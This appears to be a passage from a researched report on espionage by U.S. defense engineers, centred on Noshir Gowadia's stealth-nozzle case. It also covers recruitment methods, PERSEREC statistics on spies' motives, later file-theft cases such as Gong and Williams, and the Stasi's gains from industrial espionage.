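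The indictment gives more detail, but the jury did not have to decide each of its allegations. According to Boylan (2006), in *Isle man gave China stealth tech, feds say*, Gowadia's main contact was Tommy Wong of China's State Bureau of Foreign Experts. On the first trip, Wong and Henry Nyo accompanied him from Hong Kong to Shenzhen and on to Chengdu, a center of fighter and missile research. Gowadia gave a presentation on stealth propulsion and received $15,000 in cash. When customs officers in Hawaii asked about the money, he said it was for an antique desk. In his emails, Gowadia was "Catch a Monkey" and Wong was "Fly Monkey King".

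On April 22, 2004, Wong met Gowadia at the Hong Kong airport and arranged for him to enter the mainland without a passport stamp. In June, Wong took him to Beijing to see the facility where engineers would test the nozzle, and in November Gowadia attended a test. Prosecutors also had bills for $19,500 and $20,000. In closing arguments, they told the jury that Gowadia had pressed his contacts for more money because of his unique expertise, the Deccan Herald reported.

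The jury found that Gowadia had given China classified information twice. He first gave a presentation on the nozzle, which included an evaluation of how well a redesigned version worked. He later provided a computer file in which he predicted the missile's heat signature with his nozzle fitted and the range at which an American air-to-air missile could lock on to it. He was doing new engineering for China, not just handing over old documents.

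Estimates of Gowadia's pay differ greatly. The U.S. Department of Justice says China paid him at least $110,000. The day after the verdict, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser gave the government's figure as $84,000. Kidwell, a historian for the Air Force's investigative service, writes that investigators discovered payments of about $2 million for the cruise missile and for other secret information about the B-2.

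The $110,000 figure is the best supported for China alone. The $2 million figure covers more than China, and Gowadia had other income. His company reported receipts of nearly $750,000 from 1999 to 2003, and in 2002, before his first trip to China, he received more than $250,000 by wire from Switzerland and Australia. Some of that money may have been his own, since he kept secret Swiss accounts and used them to pay for his house. Nobody has publicly shown that $2 million came from selling secrets, and the three prospective customers in Europe and Israel he was convicted of writing to never hired him.

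### The container from Singapore

In spring 2004, a container of furniture arrived in Honolulu from Singapore with Gowadia listed as both sender and recipient. Customs officers inspected it under a Homeland Security policy, and an X-ray showed an 18-inch stack of papers. FBI agents found that the papers concerned the B-2 and infrared technology for defeating missiles. The papers included proposals for Israel, Australia and Singapore. An Air Force officer told Mohajerin that some of the material was Secret or Top Secret, and the State Department decided that ten of the documents needed an export license.

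That April, officers searched Gowadia at the airport before he flew to Hong Kong and Singapore, and found computer presentations on infrared technology in his carry-on bag. When he returned, they searched him again and copied his laptop. Reviewers told Mohajerin that the laptop held Top Secret, Secret and Confidential information.

American Kahani says the container first drew law enforcement's attention to Gowadia. Kidwell writes that Gowadia's activities came to light after he marketed his services aggressively. Both accounts can be true, because the container held some of his marketing proposals. They would conflict only if a recipient of a proposal had reported him earlier, and Mollway's summary of the FBI affidavit mentions no such report. The container is the more likely first lead because a specific inspection supports that account.

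Gowadia kept traveling to China after the searches, until June 2005. One of the two classified items on which the jury convicted him was a file named "Answers - 20 Mar 05.doc". The date in its name suggests that he sent it almost a year after agents copied his laptop. Meanwhile, investigators analyzed documents, traced money and obtained his emails. Their evidence became much stronger, but China also received more of his work.

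### The search and the written confessions

On October 13, 2005, agents searched Gowadia's house on Maui and took six computers and 40 boxes of evidence weighing 500 pounds. They interviewed him that day for about six hours in the family's crafts room. He said he knew the rules for classified material and denied having any.

The next day, Gowadia met the agents at a coffee shop, where they could not discuss secrets, and then followed them in his own vehicle to a police station. There he contradicted what he had told them the day before, admitting that he had kept classified material, used it in his business and disclosed it to foreigners. He said he had known it was wrong and that he "did it for the money".

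He then agreed to fly to Honolulu at the government's expense, where agents interviewed him in seven more sessions of six and a half to seven and a half hours each. In all, they interviewed him for roughly 60 hours before he had a lawyer. He signed a form acknowledging his rights before each session in Honolulu. He drew diagrams, described his travels and filled some seventy pages with notes. According to The Honolulu Advertiser, he wrote that helping China with the missile was "espionage and treason because I shared military secrets", and named the B-2, the A-12 attack aircraft, the F-18 and a stealthy American cruise missile among the systems he had learned from. The agents arrested him on October 26.

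### The verdict

Gowadia's trial did not begin until April 2010. The government had to check his new lawyer's background before giving the lawyer access to secrets, and the court had to decide how to present classified evidence in public. There was also a dispute over whether Gowadia was mentally fit to stand trial.

The second superseding indictment had 21 counts, and the government dropped four. On August 9, 2010, after 41 days of trial and six days of deliberation, the jury convicted Gowadia of 14 of the remaining 17. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii lists the verdicts and the later prison terms as follows.

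| What the charge concerned | Verdict | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiring to export defense services and data to China | Guilty, 1 count | 5 years |
| Exporting them without a license | Guilty, 1 count | 20 years |
| Giving China classified information to aid a foreign nation | Guilty, 2 counts; acquitted, 1 | 32 years each |
| Disclosing a presentation dated July 31, 2003 | Acquitted, 2 counts | None |
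| Sending classified information to Switzerland, Israel and Germany | Guilty, 3 counts | 10 years each |
| Exporting technical data to the same three countries | Guilty, 3 counts | 20 years each |
| Keeping national defense information | Guilty, 1 count | 10 years |
| Money laundering | Guilty, 1 count | 10 years |
| False tax returns for 2001 and 2002 | Guilty, 2 counts | 3 years each |

Gowadia serves all the terms at the same time, so the longest sets the total. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Office of Special Investigations agents instrumental in B-2 Spirit spy* had given ten years as the maximum for each export count, but this made no practical difference.

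The presentation dated July 31, 2003 is apparently the one Gowadia gave in Chengdu on his first trip. The indictment said he received $15,000 for that talk. The government claimed the presentation was Secret, but the jury acquitted him of disclosing it. Jurors do not give reasons. They may have doubted that the talk contained protected information, even though they convicted him over two later disclosures.

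### The defense and the courts' answers

Gowadia's main defense was that he had used public knowledge. He testified that he analyzed exhaust flow with information anyone could find, citing a doctoral student's thesis and charts made by Purdue University students. His lawyer, David Klein, called the nozzle design "basic stuff", according to CBS News' *Prosecutor*. American Kahani reported that witnesses from General Electric and Northrop also testified that some of the information might have been public or wrongly classified.

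The jury rejected this argument on the counts on which it convicted Gowadia, and for the export charges the government had to prove that the information was not public. In March 2009, Judge Helen Gillmor ruled that the defense could not argue that officials should never have classified the information. It could argue only that an element of a charge was missing, for instance because the information did not relate to national defense. Gowadia challenged the ruling on appeal but then withdrew the challenge. The verdict therefore does not settle whether the Air Force was right to classify everything it did.

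Gowadia's account of the B-2 figures was harder to believe. He said he could not have known the lock-on range because Northrop had not built the aircraft when he worked on it, so he had guessed or made up numbers to market himself. He also said the figure was unclassified, and meaningless because the B-2 relies on avoiding radar. He did leave before the first test flight, but engineers calculate how a design will perform long before it flies, and a lead designer's estimate could be valuable to an enemy even if it was not exact. The prosecutor, Kenneth Sorenson, called the claim that nobody could use the figures "clearly ludicrous".

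Gowadia also argued that a stealthy nozzle was pointless on a cruise missile. He said that heat-seeking missiles cannot shoot down cruise missiles, which have small engines and fly low, and that American cruise missiles have round nozzles. Colonel Roger Vincent, who had flown the F-15, testified that he had trained to use the heat-seeking AIM-9 against cruise missiles. Sorenson argued that China would not have wanted the nozzle if the threat were imaginary. This is reasonable evidence of what China believed, but it does not prove that the nozzle worked well.

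Before the trial, two experts for the defense testified that Gowadia had narcissistic personality disorder. The ruling was about his fitness to stand trial, although Kidwell describes the diagnosis as a defense against the charges. Magistrate Judge Kevin Chang found the experts not credible. He reasoned that Gowadia was unwilling, rather than unable, to work with his lawyers, and Mollway accepted his recommendation.

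Gowadia also challenged his confessions, saying agents had threatened him with the death penalty and told him they would arrest his wife and children. Two agents testified that nobody had mentioned arrest or the death penalty. After hearings on six days, Gillmor found that Gowadia's account was not credible. He did not appeal that finding.

Gowadia's lawyers argued on appeal that he had effectively been in detention from the first day, so the agents should have brought him promptly before a magistrate. Courts can exclude a confession if police delay this step without good reason. The appeals judges held that the rule did not apply because Gowadia was free to leave. He had ended sessions when he was tired and gone back to his hotel at night. When he complained about the hotel, the government moved him to a better one.

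Someone questioned for sixty hours without a lawyer could overstate their guilt, and nobody charged Gowadia with "treason". The notes alone would be weak evidence, but the prosecution also had his emails, files, bank records and the papers from his house, which support the central admissions.

### Sentence and later challenges

Gowadia qualified for life in prison under the advisory sentencing guidelines, but Mollway sentenced him to 32 years on January 24, 2011. She said he had lied on the witness stand, but she took into account his age, his earlier work for the government and the absence of any evidence that he had caused actual harm to the United States, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *B-2 'father' gets 32 years*. He may still have caused harm, because the effects of a leaked design may be secret or take years to appear. But the lack of evidence is a reason to be careful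 with accounts that link him to China's later stealth aircraft. The Star-Advertiser noted another suggested source for that technology, an American stealth fighter shot down over Serbia in 1999.

In court Gowadia said he was innocent and accused government witnesses of lying. He complained that one agent had misspelled "nozzle".

The appeals court upheld his convictions in July 2014. That September he asked the trial court to set aside his sentence, alleging, among other things, a faulty search warrant, false evidence and poor work by his lawyers. Mollway denied the request without a hearing in October 2015. She held that he was mostly repeating arguments he had lost or raising ones he should have made on appeal, so she did not reassess the science. In one claim he said he had gone to China to market a way of reducing drag on supertankers, but at trial he had testified that this was a cover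 story he used to avoid being hassled.

In August 2024 the court reduced his sentence to 27 years, and his projected release date is in October 2028.

### Money or grievance

Prosecutors said Gowadia spied to pay for his house. He had taken out a construction loan for a $1.8 million home on a cliff above the sea, and the mortgage cost about $15,000 a month. Sorenson told the jury that "the desperation began once he started building that house". Gowadia himself had said he acted for money. To keep more of it, he moved foreign income through three entities, including a supposed children's charity in Liechtenstein that he admitted at trial he had never used to make donations. He reported owing no tax for 2001, but an Internal Revenue Service witness calculated that he owed $41,400.

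The house cannot fully explain Gowadia's conduct. The $110,000 from China would have covered the mortgage for about seven months, and he was already teaching the course abroad in 1999, the year he bought the land. Around the time of his first trip to China, he sold another house for $575,000, about $100,000 below his asking price, because, the buyer told Boylan, he felt sorry for her. A man desperate for cash would be unlikely to do that. He may have been less desperate than used to living well, with a business that depended on impressing foreign clients.

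Evidence of Gowadia's grievance dates to 1993, when he fell out with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, over technology for eliminating aircraft contrails. He had expected a $2 million contract, but the agency went ahead without him. American Kahani quotes an angry letter to a relative in which he claimed to have conceived the B-2's whole propulsion system. It also quotes an FBI statement in which he wrote, "I am extremely well respected around the world, except in my own country". He said he worked with other countries partly because they respected him. A neighbor remembered him claiming an IQ of 220 at their first meeting.

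The evidence that Gowadia acted for money is stronger, since it appears in his first confession, his emails and his accounts. The evidence for grievance comes mainly from his own explanations, and someone who has sold secrets has a reason to cite wounded pride rather than greed. Still, the two motives are hard to separate. When his clearance ended in 1997, he lost both his best-paid work and the community that knew what he had achieved, and his foreign customers offered him a way to regain some of each.

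## How engineers were recruited and why they agreed

Chinese officials sent Dongfan Chung requests for information, and the main US database of spies lists him as a recruit. It lists Noshir Gowadia, who went looking for customers, as a volunteer. Most people in the database volunteered, but foreign intelligence services have taken a particular interest in technical staff and have several ways of approaching them.

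### The PERSEREC database

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analyzes a database of 209 Americans who spied or tried to spy during those years. The database belongs to the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a Defense Department office founded in 1986 after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had sold secrets to the Soviet Union for nearly two decades. Researchers compiled it mainly from newspapers, books and other public sources. They included people convicted in court and some who defected, killed themselves before trial or pleaded guilty to a lesser charge. They left out foreign intelligence officers and could not include spies who have not been caught or whose cases are still secret.

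Herbig's figures add up to 120 volunteers and 87 recruits, with two people unclassified. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57 of the 87, and friends or relatives recruited the other 30.

Volunteers are probably overrepresented among known spies because they are easier to catch. Many of them approach foreign embassies, which the FBI watches. Among the 150 people studied in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), volunteers made up 92 percent of those whom the authorities stopped before they passed anything, but 53 percent of those who succeeded.

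The labels "recruit" and "volunteer" are also rough. Chung is listed as a recruit from 1979, although he sent the first of the only known letters from around that year. John Reece Roth, an emeritus physics professor, is listed as a volunteer, although he had not approached an intelligence service. His crime was sharing export-controlled drone research with foreign graduate students and contacts in China.

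Foreign services seem to have sought out people with technical knowledge. Herbig and Wiskoff report that 42 percent of the 32 people these services had recruited by 2001 worked in scientific or professional jobs, compared with 18 percent of everyone in the database they studied.

Contractor employees made up 12 percent of the people who began spying before 1980 and 21 percent of those who began in 1990 or later. Herbig thinks the increase likely reflects the government's greater use of contractors after the September 11, 2001, attacks. But the count is unreliable. Herbig and Wiskoff had found 35 contractor employees among 150 people, while the later, larger database has only 30, so the researchers must have reclassified or removed some.

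### Friendship that turns into payment

William Bell was a radar engineer at Hughes Aircraft in California, where he had worked for more than two decades. In the late 1970s he was short of money after a divorce, tax debts and a bankruptcy. His neighbor Marian Zacharski sold machine tools for a Polish company and worked for Polish intelligence. They played tennis and became close friends.

Zacharski first asked for unclassified material about Bell's work and paid him as if Bell were a consultant. Bell later gave him Secret documents. PERSEREC dates the start of his spying to October 1978. Eventually Bell photographed documents with a camera the Poles had given him and took the film to meetings in Austria and Switzerland. By then he could not have believed he was just advising a machine tool salesman. He received about $110,000 before his arrest in June 1981.

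This gradual approach worked partly because Bell was already used to the money when Zacharski's requests became clearly criminal. If Bell had refused, he would have lost an income he badly needed and probably a friend.

The approach can also be romantic. In 2011 Benjamin Bishop, a 59-year-old retired Army officer who worked for a contractor at US Pacific Command, met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a defense conference in Hawaii. According to Herbig, they became lovers, and she asked him for advice and sources for her research. He began taking classified documents home to review before answering her questions. Eventually he emailed her classified information and talked to her about nuclear war plans and early-warning radar.

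Bishop's clearance required him to report contacts with foreigners. On the forms he changed his girlfriend's name to a masculine version, so he clearly knew he had something to hide. Newspapers called the affair a "honey trap", but prosecutors neither charged nor named the woman, so it is unclear whether she worked for Chinese intelligence or was a student who asked a well-informed lover for help.

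Sometimes the recruiter is an American. Ruby Schuler was an executive secretary at Systems Control, a California defense contractor. Herbig and Wiskoff describe her as an alcoholic who was bitter about how her employer treated her. From 1979 she let her lover, James Harper, into the office on evenings and weekends to copy Secret documents from her boss's safe. He promised to take care of her, and he sold the copies to Polish intelligence for at least $250,000.

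### The invitation to lecture

Xu Yanjun was an officer in the Jiangsu provincial branch of China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency. From 2013 he targeted aviation experts at foreign companies, often by having someone invite them to speak at a Chinese university.

In March 2017 an engineer at GE Aviation in Ohio received an invitation to speak at an aeronautics university in Nanjing. He gave the talk in June. Xu met him under a false name, posing as an official of a science promotion association, and the hosts paid him $3,500 plus his travel costs.

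In early 2018 Xu asked the engineer for information about GE's specifications and design process, and then for a list of the files on his work computer. Xu also began to arrange a meeting in Europe. By this time the engineer was cooperating with the FBI. Belgian police arrested Xu when he arrived for the meeting in April 2018, and an American jury convicted him in 2021. The later exchanges are good evidence of what Xu wanted, but because the FBI was involved, they do not show what the engineer would have done on his own.

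An engineer can legally give a talk abroad if it contains only public information. The invitation is flattering, and the talk gives the hosts a natural reason to stay in touch. If they then ask for a list of the files on the engineer's company laptop, it would be hard for the engineer to claim that this was still an academic exchange, because a university audience has no need for such a list.

Arthur Gau, an engineer at Honeywell, testified at Xu's trial that he had also traveled to China to give presentations. He pleaded guilty to exporting controlled technical information without a license.

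The method was not new. Chung's hosts had given him his tasking list on a visit to China in 1985.

### The false recruiter

Shapour Moinian, a former soldier, was working for a cleared contractor on military aviation projects when someone in China contacted him. This person claimed to represent a technical recruiting company and offered him consulting work for China's aviation industry. In March 2017 Moinian went to Hong Kong to meet the supposed recruiter. He agreed to provide information on several types of American aircraft and accepted between $7,000 and $10,000 in cash.

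That September, during a stopover at the Shanghai airport, he handed over a thumb drive containing a contractor's proprietary material. He arranged for the payment to go to his stepdaughter's bank account in South Korea and told her it was for consulting.

In his 2022 plea agreement, Moinian admitted that he had known since the Hong Kong meeting that he was dealing with people who worked for the Chinese government or under its direction. If so, the job offer gave him a respectable excuse more than it deceived him. Defendants have reasons to accept the prosecution's wording in plea agreements, but the roundabout way he collected the money also suggests that he knew.

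Recruiters can now make this kind of approach online, to many people at once. On June 10, 2026, federal authorities seized 13 websites of fake consulting companies. The Justice Department, citing an FBI affidavit, said the organizers had been creating such sites since November 2023. They advertised jobs with titles like "Senior Analyst" on platforms such as Upwork and Wellfound, seeking current and former government and military employees.

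The recruiters used contracts and confidentiality agreements to make the companies look legitimate. They offered relatively large fees for research reports and pressed candidates for "exclusive" or "insider" information. They also used stolen identities and AI-generated photographs, and disguised the source of the payments with cryptocurrency. A candidate could at first have believed this was ordinary freelance work, but that became much less plausible once the client asked for reports the candidate had a duty to keep confidential.

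An FBI official attributed the 13 seized websites to Chinese intelligence services, but the people behind them denied that any foreign government was involved. A week before the seizures, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States had warned that China was using job sites in this way, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FBI seizes 13 websites that officials say were used by China* (2026).

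It is less clear whether the sites threatened engineers in particular. One advertised job was "International Affairs Consultant", and one site was called GeoIndopacific, which suggests the recruiters mainly wanted policy and military analysts. The Justice Department did not identify anyone who had given the recruiters classified information.

### The engineer who offers himself

John Charlton, an engineer at Lockheed in the 1980s, retired early in 1989. He was unhappy with the terms of his retirement and took classified documents on the Navy's stealth and anti-submarine programs with him. In 1993 he began trying to sell them, and on five occasions he offered them for $100,000 to people who turned out to be working for the FBI. Herbig lists France as the intended recipient. Charlton pleaded guilty and was sentenced to two years in prison and a $50,000 fine.

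Charlton chose both the documents and the price himself, so no recruiter drew him in with small requests. He had already done wrong before he found a buyer, because he had no right to take the documents home when he retired.

Ronald Hoffman worked on rocket exhaust at Science Applications, a contractor in Los Angeles, and complained that the company underpaid him. In 1986 he started his own company, Plume Technologies, and sold versions of classified research to Japanese companies for more than $600,000, according to Herbig and Wiskoff. Like Gowadia, he could present these sales as consulting. He was convicted of illegally exporting technology with military uses.

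The Air Force discharged Allen Davies, a sergeant, for poor performance in 1984, and he went to work for Ford Aerospace in California. Two years later he offered the Soviet consulate in San Francisco information about Air Force reconnaissance that he remembered from his service. He said he wanted revenge on the Air Force for treating him unfairly. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at Northrop, also volunteered to sell secrets to the Soviets, but the buyers he met were undercover FBI agents.

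Grievances like these are more common among volunteers. Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers*, a government study of 148 cases up to 1998, found disgruntlement or revenge among the motives of 36 percent of volunteers and 17 percent of people recruited by foreign services.

### Motives and pay

PERSEREC's researchers recorded up to three motives for each person. The table gives Herbig's counts of how many people had each motive, whether or not it was their main one. The rows on volunteering and payment leave out people for whom the researchers had no information.

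| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Money | 60% | 78% | 55% |
| Divided loyalties | 25% | 24% | 45% |
| Grievance | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| Recognition or ego | 3% | 9% | 27% |
| Received no payment | 35% | 60% | 68% |
| Received $100,000 or more | 19% | 7% | 6% |

Money was the most common motive in every period. It was especially common in the 1980s because many young enlisted men tried to sell secrets then, usually without success. From 1990 on, divided loyalties (putting another country or cause before the United States) were almost as common as money.

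Part of that change comes from PERSEREC including more cases in recent years of leaking to the press, acting as a foreign agent, breaking export rules and stealing trade secrets. Herbig gives this as one reason for the rise in divided loyalties, along with easier travel and communication and more people with foreign ties in sensitive jobs. The leakers may also explain some of the increase in recognition as a motive, since they wanted the public to see what they had revealed.

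Motives are the least certain part of the database because the researchers inferred them largely from press reports, and spies who have been caught tend to describe their reasons in flattering terms. Recognition was the main motive for only two of the 209 spies. It was more often combined with another motive, as it was for Gowadia, who had wounded pride but also wanted money.

Blackmail is rarer in real cases than in spy fiction. Coercion was the main motive for only five people, all of whom began spying before 1980.

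Among spies with only one known motive in Herbig and Wiskoff's data, 38 of 49 members of the military spied for money, compared with 9 of 35 civilians. Eleven of the 35 civilians acted from divided loyalties, the motive that best fits Chung's letters. The civilian figures combine contractors with government officials and people in unrelated jobs, so they are only a rough guide to engineers. But they suggest that the typical engineer who spied was unlike an indebted young soldier.

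Spying usually paid little or nothing. Of the 94 people known to have received no money, the authorities stopped 46 before they could pass anything, and another 24 acted out of ideology or loyalty and did not ask for payment. Only 3 of the 50 people in the latest period whose pay is known received $100,000 or more. Bell, Hoffman and Gowadia were unusually well paid, possibly because they sold expertise over several years, while many of the soldiers had only a few documents to offer.

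### Intentions at the time of hiring

Security specialists often say that spies changed after they were hired, and the data mostly support this. Herbig and Wiskoff conclude that "very few people" apply for access to classified information intending to spy. They give one clear exception, Edward Buchanan, who admitted joining the Air Force planning to sell secrets.

The two PERSEREC studies also describe at least five people who were apparently already committed to a foreign power when they took the jobs in which they spied:

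- Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez while she was a graduate student, before her career in government.
- Velazquez recruited Ana Montes, who became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top analyst on Cuba.
- Cuban intelligence told Kendall Myers to look for work in Washington that would give him access to secrets, and he joined the State Department.
- Karl Koecher was a Czechoslovak mole in the CIA.
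- Larry Chin, who also worked for the CIA, seems to have begun helping the Chinese Communists as a college student.

Buchanan brings the total to six of the 209, or about 3 percent. The true share could be higher, because public sources often do not show when someone first thought of spying. None of the six was an engineer at a defense contractor.

The engineers turned to espionage well into their careers or after retiring. Chung had worked in the industry for about 15 years before his 1979 letter. Bell had been at Hughes for more than two decades when Zacharski befriended him, and Charlton had been retired for four years when he began looking for a buyer. There is no evidence that any of them took a job in order to spy.

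About a quarter of the spies in Herbig and Wiskoff's study had gone through a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before they decided to spy. Herbig found reports of debt trouble for a third of the people in the larger database. Neither figure shows that crises or debts cause spying, because many people with clearances have the same problems and never spy. A fair test would compare the spies with colleagues in similar jobs who did not spy.

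Some of the relevant traits also predated the spies' careers. John Walker had burglary convictions before he joined the Navy, and Chung's attachment to China may have been older than his career.

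## How technical knowledge left the workplace and what it was worth

William Bell photographed documents for Polish intelligence, Shapour Moinian handed over a thumb drive, and Noshir Gowadia flew to China to help design a missile part. Technical knowledge can leave a company on paper, as digital files, or in the head of someone who then works for the recipient. The form determines how much one person can take, what evidence remains, and how useful the knowledge is to the recipient.

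### Documents on paper

Dongfan Chung, who joined Rockwell in 1973, had more than 300,000 pages of company documents at home. If he had collected them evenly from then until 2006, about 33 years of 240 working days each, he would have taken home about 38 pages a day, a stack less than half a centimeter thick that fits inside a folded newspaper. The whole collection, if printed on one side, would weigh about 1.4 metric tons.

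The average may hide a few bulk removals. An archive box holds about 2,500 sheets, so 120 boxes would have held everything. When the shuttle group moved to a smaller building in 1999, its engineers threw out and boxed up old papers, and a few carloads then could have equaled years of daily carrying. Some of the papers came from jobs he held before 1973. Neither court worked out when most of the pages left. Bag checks might catch someone who takes a folder home every evening, but a company has to supervise an office move to catch someone who loads a car during it.

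Copying a paper report leaves few traces at work, because the original stays on the shelf and doesn't show who has read it. Evidence builds up in the homes of people who keep what they take, as Chung did. A foreign engineer can read a stolen report without special equipment, but first has to find the useful pages and can't ask anyone about what the report leaves out. Chung's index of the shuttle specifications would have helped an engineer find pages, but not fill in missing information.

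### Digital files

A thumb drive can hold thousands of files, and copying them leaves the originals in place, so nothing appears to be missing. But computers can record who copied a file and when, so a digital theft can leave far better evidence at the workplace than a paper one, provided the employer keeps those records and someone checks them. Chung seems to have understood this, since he painted over user names and download times on his printouts.

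The insiders and their thefts varied considerably in four later cases. The table gives dates of arrest or charging, which are the latest possible dates of discovery because investigators must have known something earlier.

| | Role | Time in the job | What he took | Exposure | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixing Liu | Senior engineer, L-3 Communications | 2009–2010 | Thousands of files | Arrested March 2011, at most 26 months after joining | 70 months (2013) |
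| Wei Sun | Electrical engineer, Raytheon | 10 years | Missile data on a laptop, amount not published | Charged in 2019, within a year of his trip | 38 months (2020) |
| Chenguang Gong | Chip design manager at an unnamed company | Under 4 months | More than 3,600 files | Arrested February 2024, 10 months after the first transfer | 46 months (2025) |
| Peter Williams | General manager, L3Harris Trenchant | Joined a predecessor company after the mid-2010s, left in August 2025 | Eight software components | About 3 years after the first theft | 87 months (2026) |

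Liu worked in L-3's space and navigation unit in New Jersey, according to RTTNews' *US Jails Former L-3 Employee For Taking Military Data To China*. Many of his files concerned a disk resonator gyroscope, a sensor a few millimeters across that lets a drone or missile find its target without satellite guidance. L-3 and a small company were secretly developing an advanced version for the US military. The Japan Times' *Chinese sentenced for military data theft* (2013) reported that Liu violated an American arms embargo by taking the files to China.

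Sun took his company laptop on a personal trip to China between December 2018 and January 2019. The laptop contained unclassified but export-controlled data associated with an advanced missile guidance system, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Raytheon Engineer Sentenced for Exporting Sensitive Military-Related Technology to China*. He had a Secret clearance, according to court records cited in ABC15's *Former Arizona Raytheon engineer faces prison after exporting sensitive missile technology*, and Raytheon had trained him to handle such material.

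Sun pleaded guilty to exporting the data without a license. Taking the laptop to China was enough for that offense, so prosecutors did not have to show that anyone there had opened it. A senior Justice Department official, John Demers, said Sun had "delivered that controlled technology to China", but the department did not name a recipient. Although the case is good evidence that controlled data left the United States, it only weakly supports the claim that the Chinese military obtained it.

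Gong had much less time than Sun. A research and development company in the Los Angeles area hired him in January 2023 to manage the design of chips for its infrared sensors. From about March 30 until his employment ended on April 26, he moved more than 3,600 files from his work laptop to three personal storage devices, according to the Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. That is about 180 files per working day. The total is roughly five times the number of shuttle database documents that agents found in Chung's house.

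Some of Gong's files contained designs for chips that help satellites detect missile launches and help aircraft track incoming threats. Others were blueprints for housings that hold sensors and keep them extremely cold. Many had markings such as "proprietary" or "export controlled". FBI agents arrested him on February 6, 2024 (McLaughlin, 2025, *Chinese American Pleads Guilty to Stealing US Missile-Detection Technology for China*).

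It is unclear whom Gong meant the files for. He transferred more than 1,800 of them after accepting a job with one of the company's main competitors, which suggests a commercial motive. But he had spent years offering his skills to the Chinese government, and prosecutors called the theft the culmination of a long pattern of stealing technology to benefit China's military. He pleaded guilty to one count of theft of trade secrets, not to economic espionage. In announcing his sentence, the Department of Justice did not claim that any of the 3,600 files had reached China.

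Williams was a manager rather than a working engineer. Lawfare reported that he was an Australian who had spent several years at his country's signals intelligence agency before joining one of the companies that became Trenchant. Trenchant, part of the defense contractor L3Harris, develops exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to break into a device. He stayed there until August 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

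Over three years, Williams stole eight exploit components that his employer meant to sell only to the US government and select allies. He sold them to a Russian broker that advertises to customers including the Russian government, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Officials said he sold them for "up to $4 million" in cryptocurrency, but the judge ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million. The difference probably reflects later payments that the contracts promised but the broker never made. The court left restitution to a later hearing.

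Liu's and Gong's files described hardware that someone would still have to manufacture. A buyer can use a working exploit as soon as it arrives, and the same would be true of a copy of an AI model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Counting files is therefore a poor way to compare such thefts, and Williams, who took eight components, received the longest sentence of the four.

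### Expertise delivered in person

An engineer who works for the recipient may not need to take anything from the office, because he can rely on memory, which access logs cannot record. When Gowadia worked for China, the traces were in his travel, emails and bank accounts, where his former employer could not have noticed them.

An engineer who sells his knowledge can answer the recipient's questions. Gowadia could design a nozzle for a Chinese missile and help revise it after a test, whereas a stolen drawing would show only a nozzle made for an American engine. The Russian broker that bought Williams's software also wanted this kind of help, even though the software was ready to use. According to the Department of Justice, Williams's contracts provided for a payment for each sale and periodic payments for follow-on support.

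Between about 2014 and 2022, Gong applied repeatedly to China's "talent programs", which recruit experts working abroad. In 2014 he proposed making high-performance analog-to-digital converters in China like those made by his employer, a Dallas company. These chips turn a continuous signal, such as a radar echo, into numbers, and he noted in his applications that they determine a radar's accuracy and range. In 2020 he proposed sensors for military night-vision goggles. He wrote in a 2019 email that he "took a risk" by traveling to China for the programs, because he worked for an American military company.

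Applying to a foreign talent program is not in itself evidence of theft. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) reports that more than 7,000 people had taken part in the best-known one, the Thousand Talents Program, by 2018. It notes that most forms of research collaboration are legitimate, although some participants passed on technology without permission. Engineers are generally free to use the skills they have built up over a career. When an engineer passes on knowledge from memory, prosecutors have to separate the protected facts from that general skill, which is much harder than showing a jury a file marked "proprietary".

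### What East Germany gained

The most detailed evidence on what stolen technology is worth to a country comes from East Germany, because its spies' records survived. The Stasi, the East German security ministry, kept a database of the scientific and technical material its informants in the West supplied. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) compares this flow of information with the productivity of industries in East and West Germany.

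The database lists 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989 and 2,968 informants. The economists Glitz and Meyersson explained in a 2017 working paper that Stasi evaluators had recorded the date, the source and a few keywords for each item. They matched as many of the 2,000 most common keywords as they could to 16 industries, and used these matches to assign 151,627 of the items to an industry. Most of the informants in West Germany were salaried employees, mainly engineers or people with science degrees, and often in the middle ranks.

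The process could start with a request for specific items, much like the tasking lists in the American cases. In November 1986 the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, an East German optics company, asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the 1-megabit memory chip. In 1988 an informant code-named "Zelter" delivered information on manufacturing highly integrated circuits and a memory chip, and another, "Joker", obtained the technology for the 1-megabit chip.

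To measure the benefit, the economists used total factor productivity, which rises when a factory makes more with the same workers and machines. They tested whether East Germany narrowed its productivity gap with West Germany more in industries about which the Stasi had recently received more information. They controlled for how far behind each industry started and for each country's own research, measured by patent applications.

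The Stasi may have sent its spies after industries in which East Germany was already investing heavily, and which would have improved anyway. To reduce this problem, the economists repeated the analysis using only informants already active at the start of the period, whom the Stasi could not have recruited in response to later plans. They also used the sudden loss of some informants, which cut off information for reasons that probably had little to do with an industry's prospects. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects than the original one. The stolen information had no effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed economies, as one would expect if only East Germany was using it.

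Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the espionage, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. That difference was worth roughly 10 billion euros a year, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020). The exact size is uncertain. In the 2017 version of their paper, the economists called the overall effect "quantitatively modest" and estimated that the average productivity gap of 189 percent would have been 6.3 percentage points wider without the espionage.

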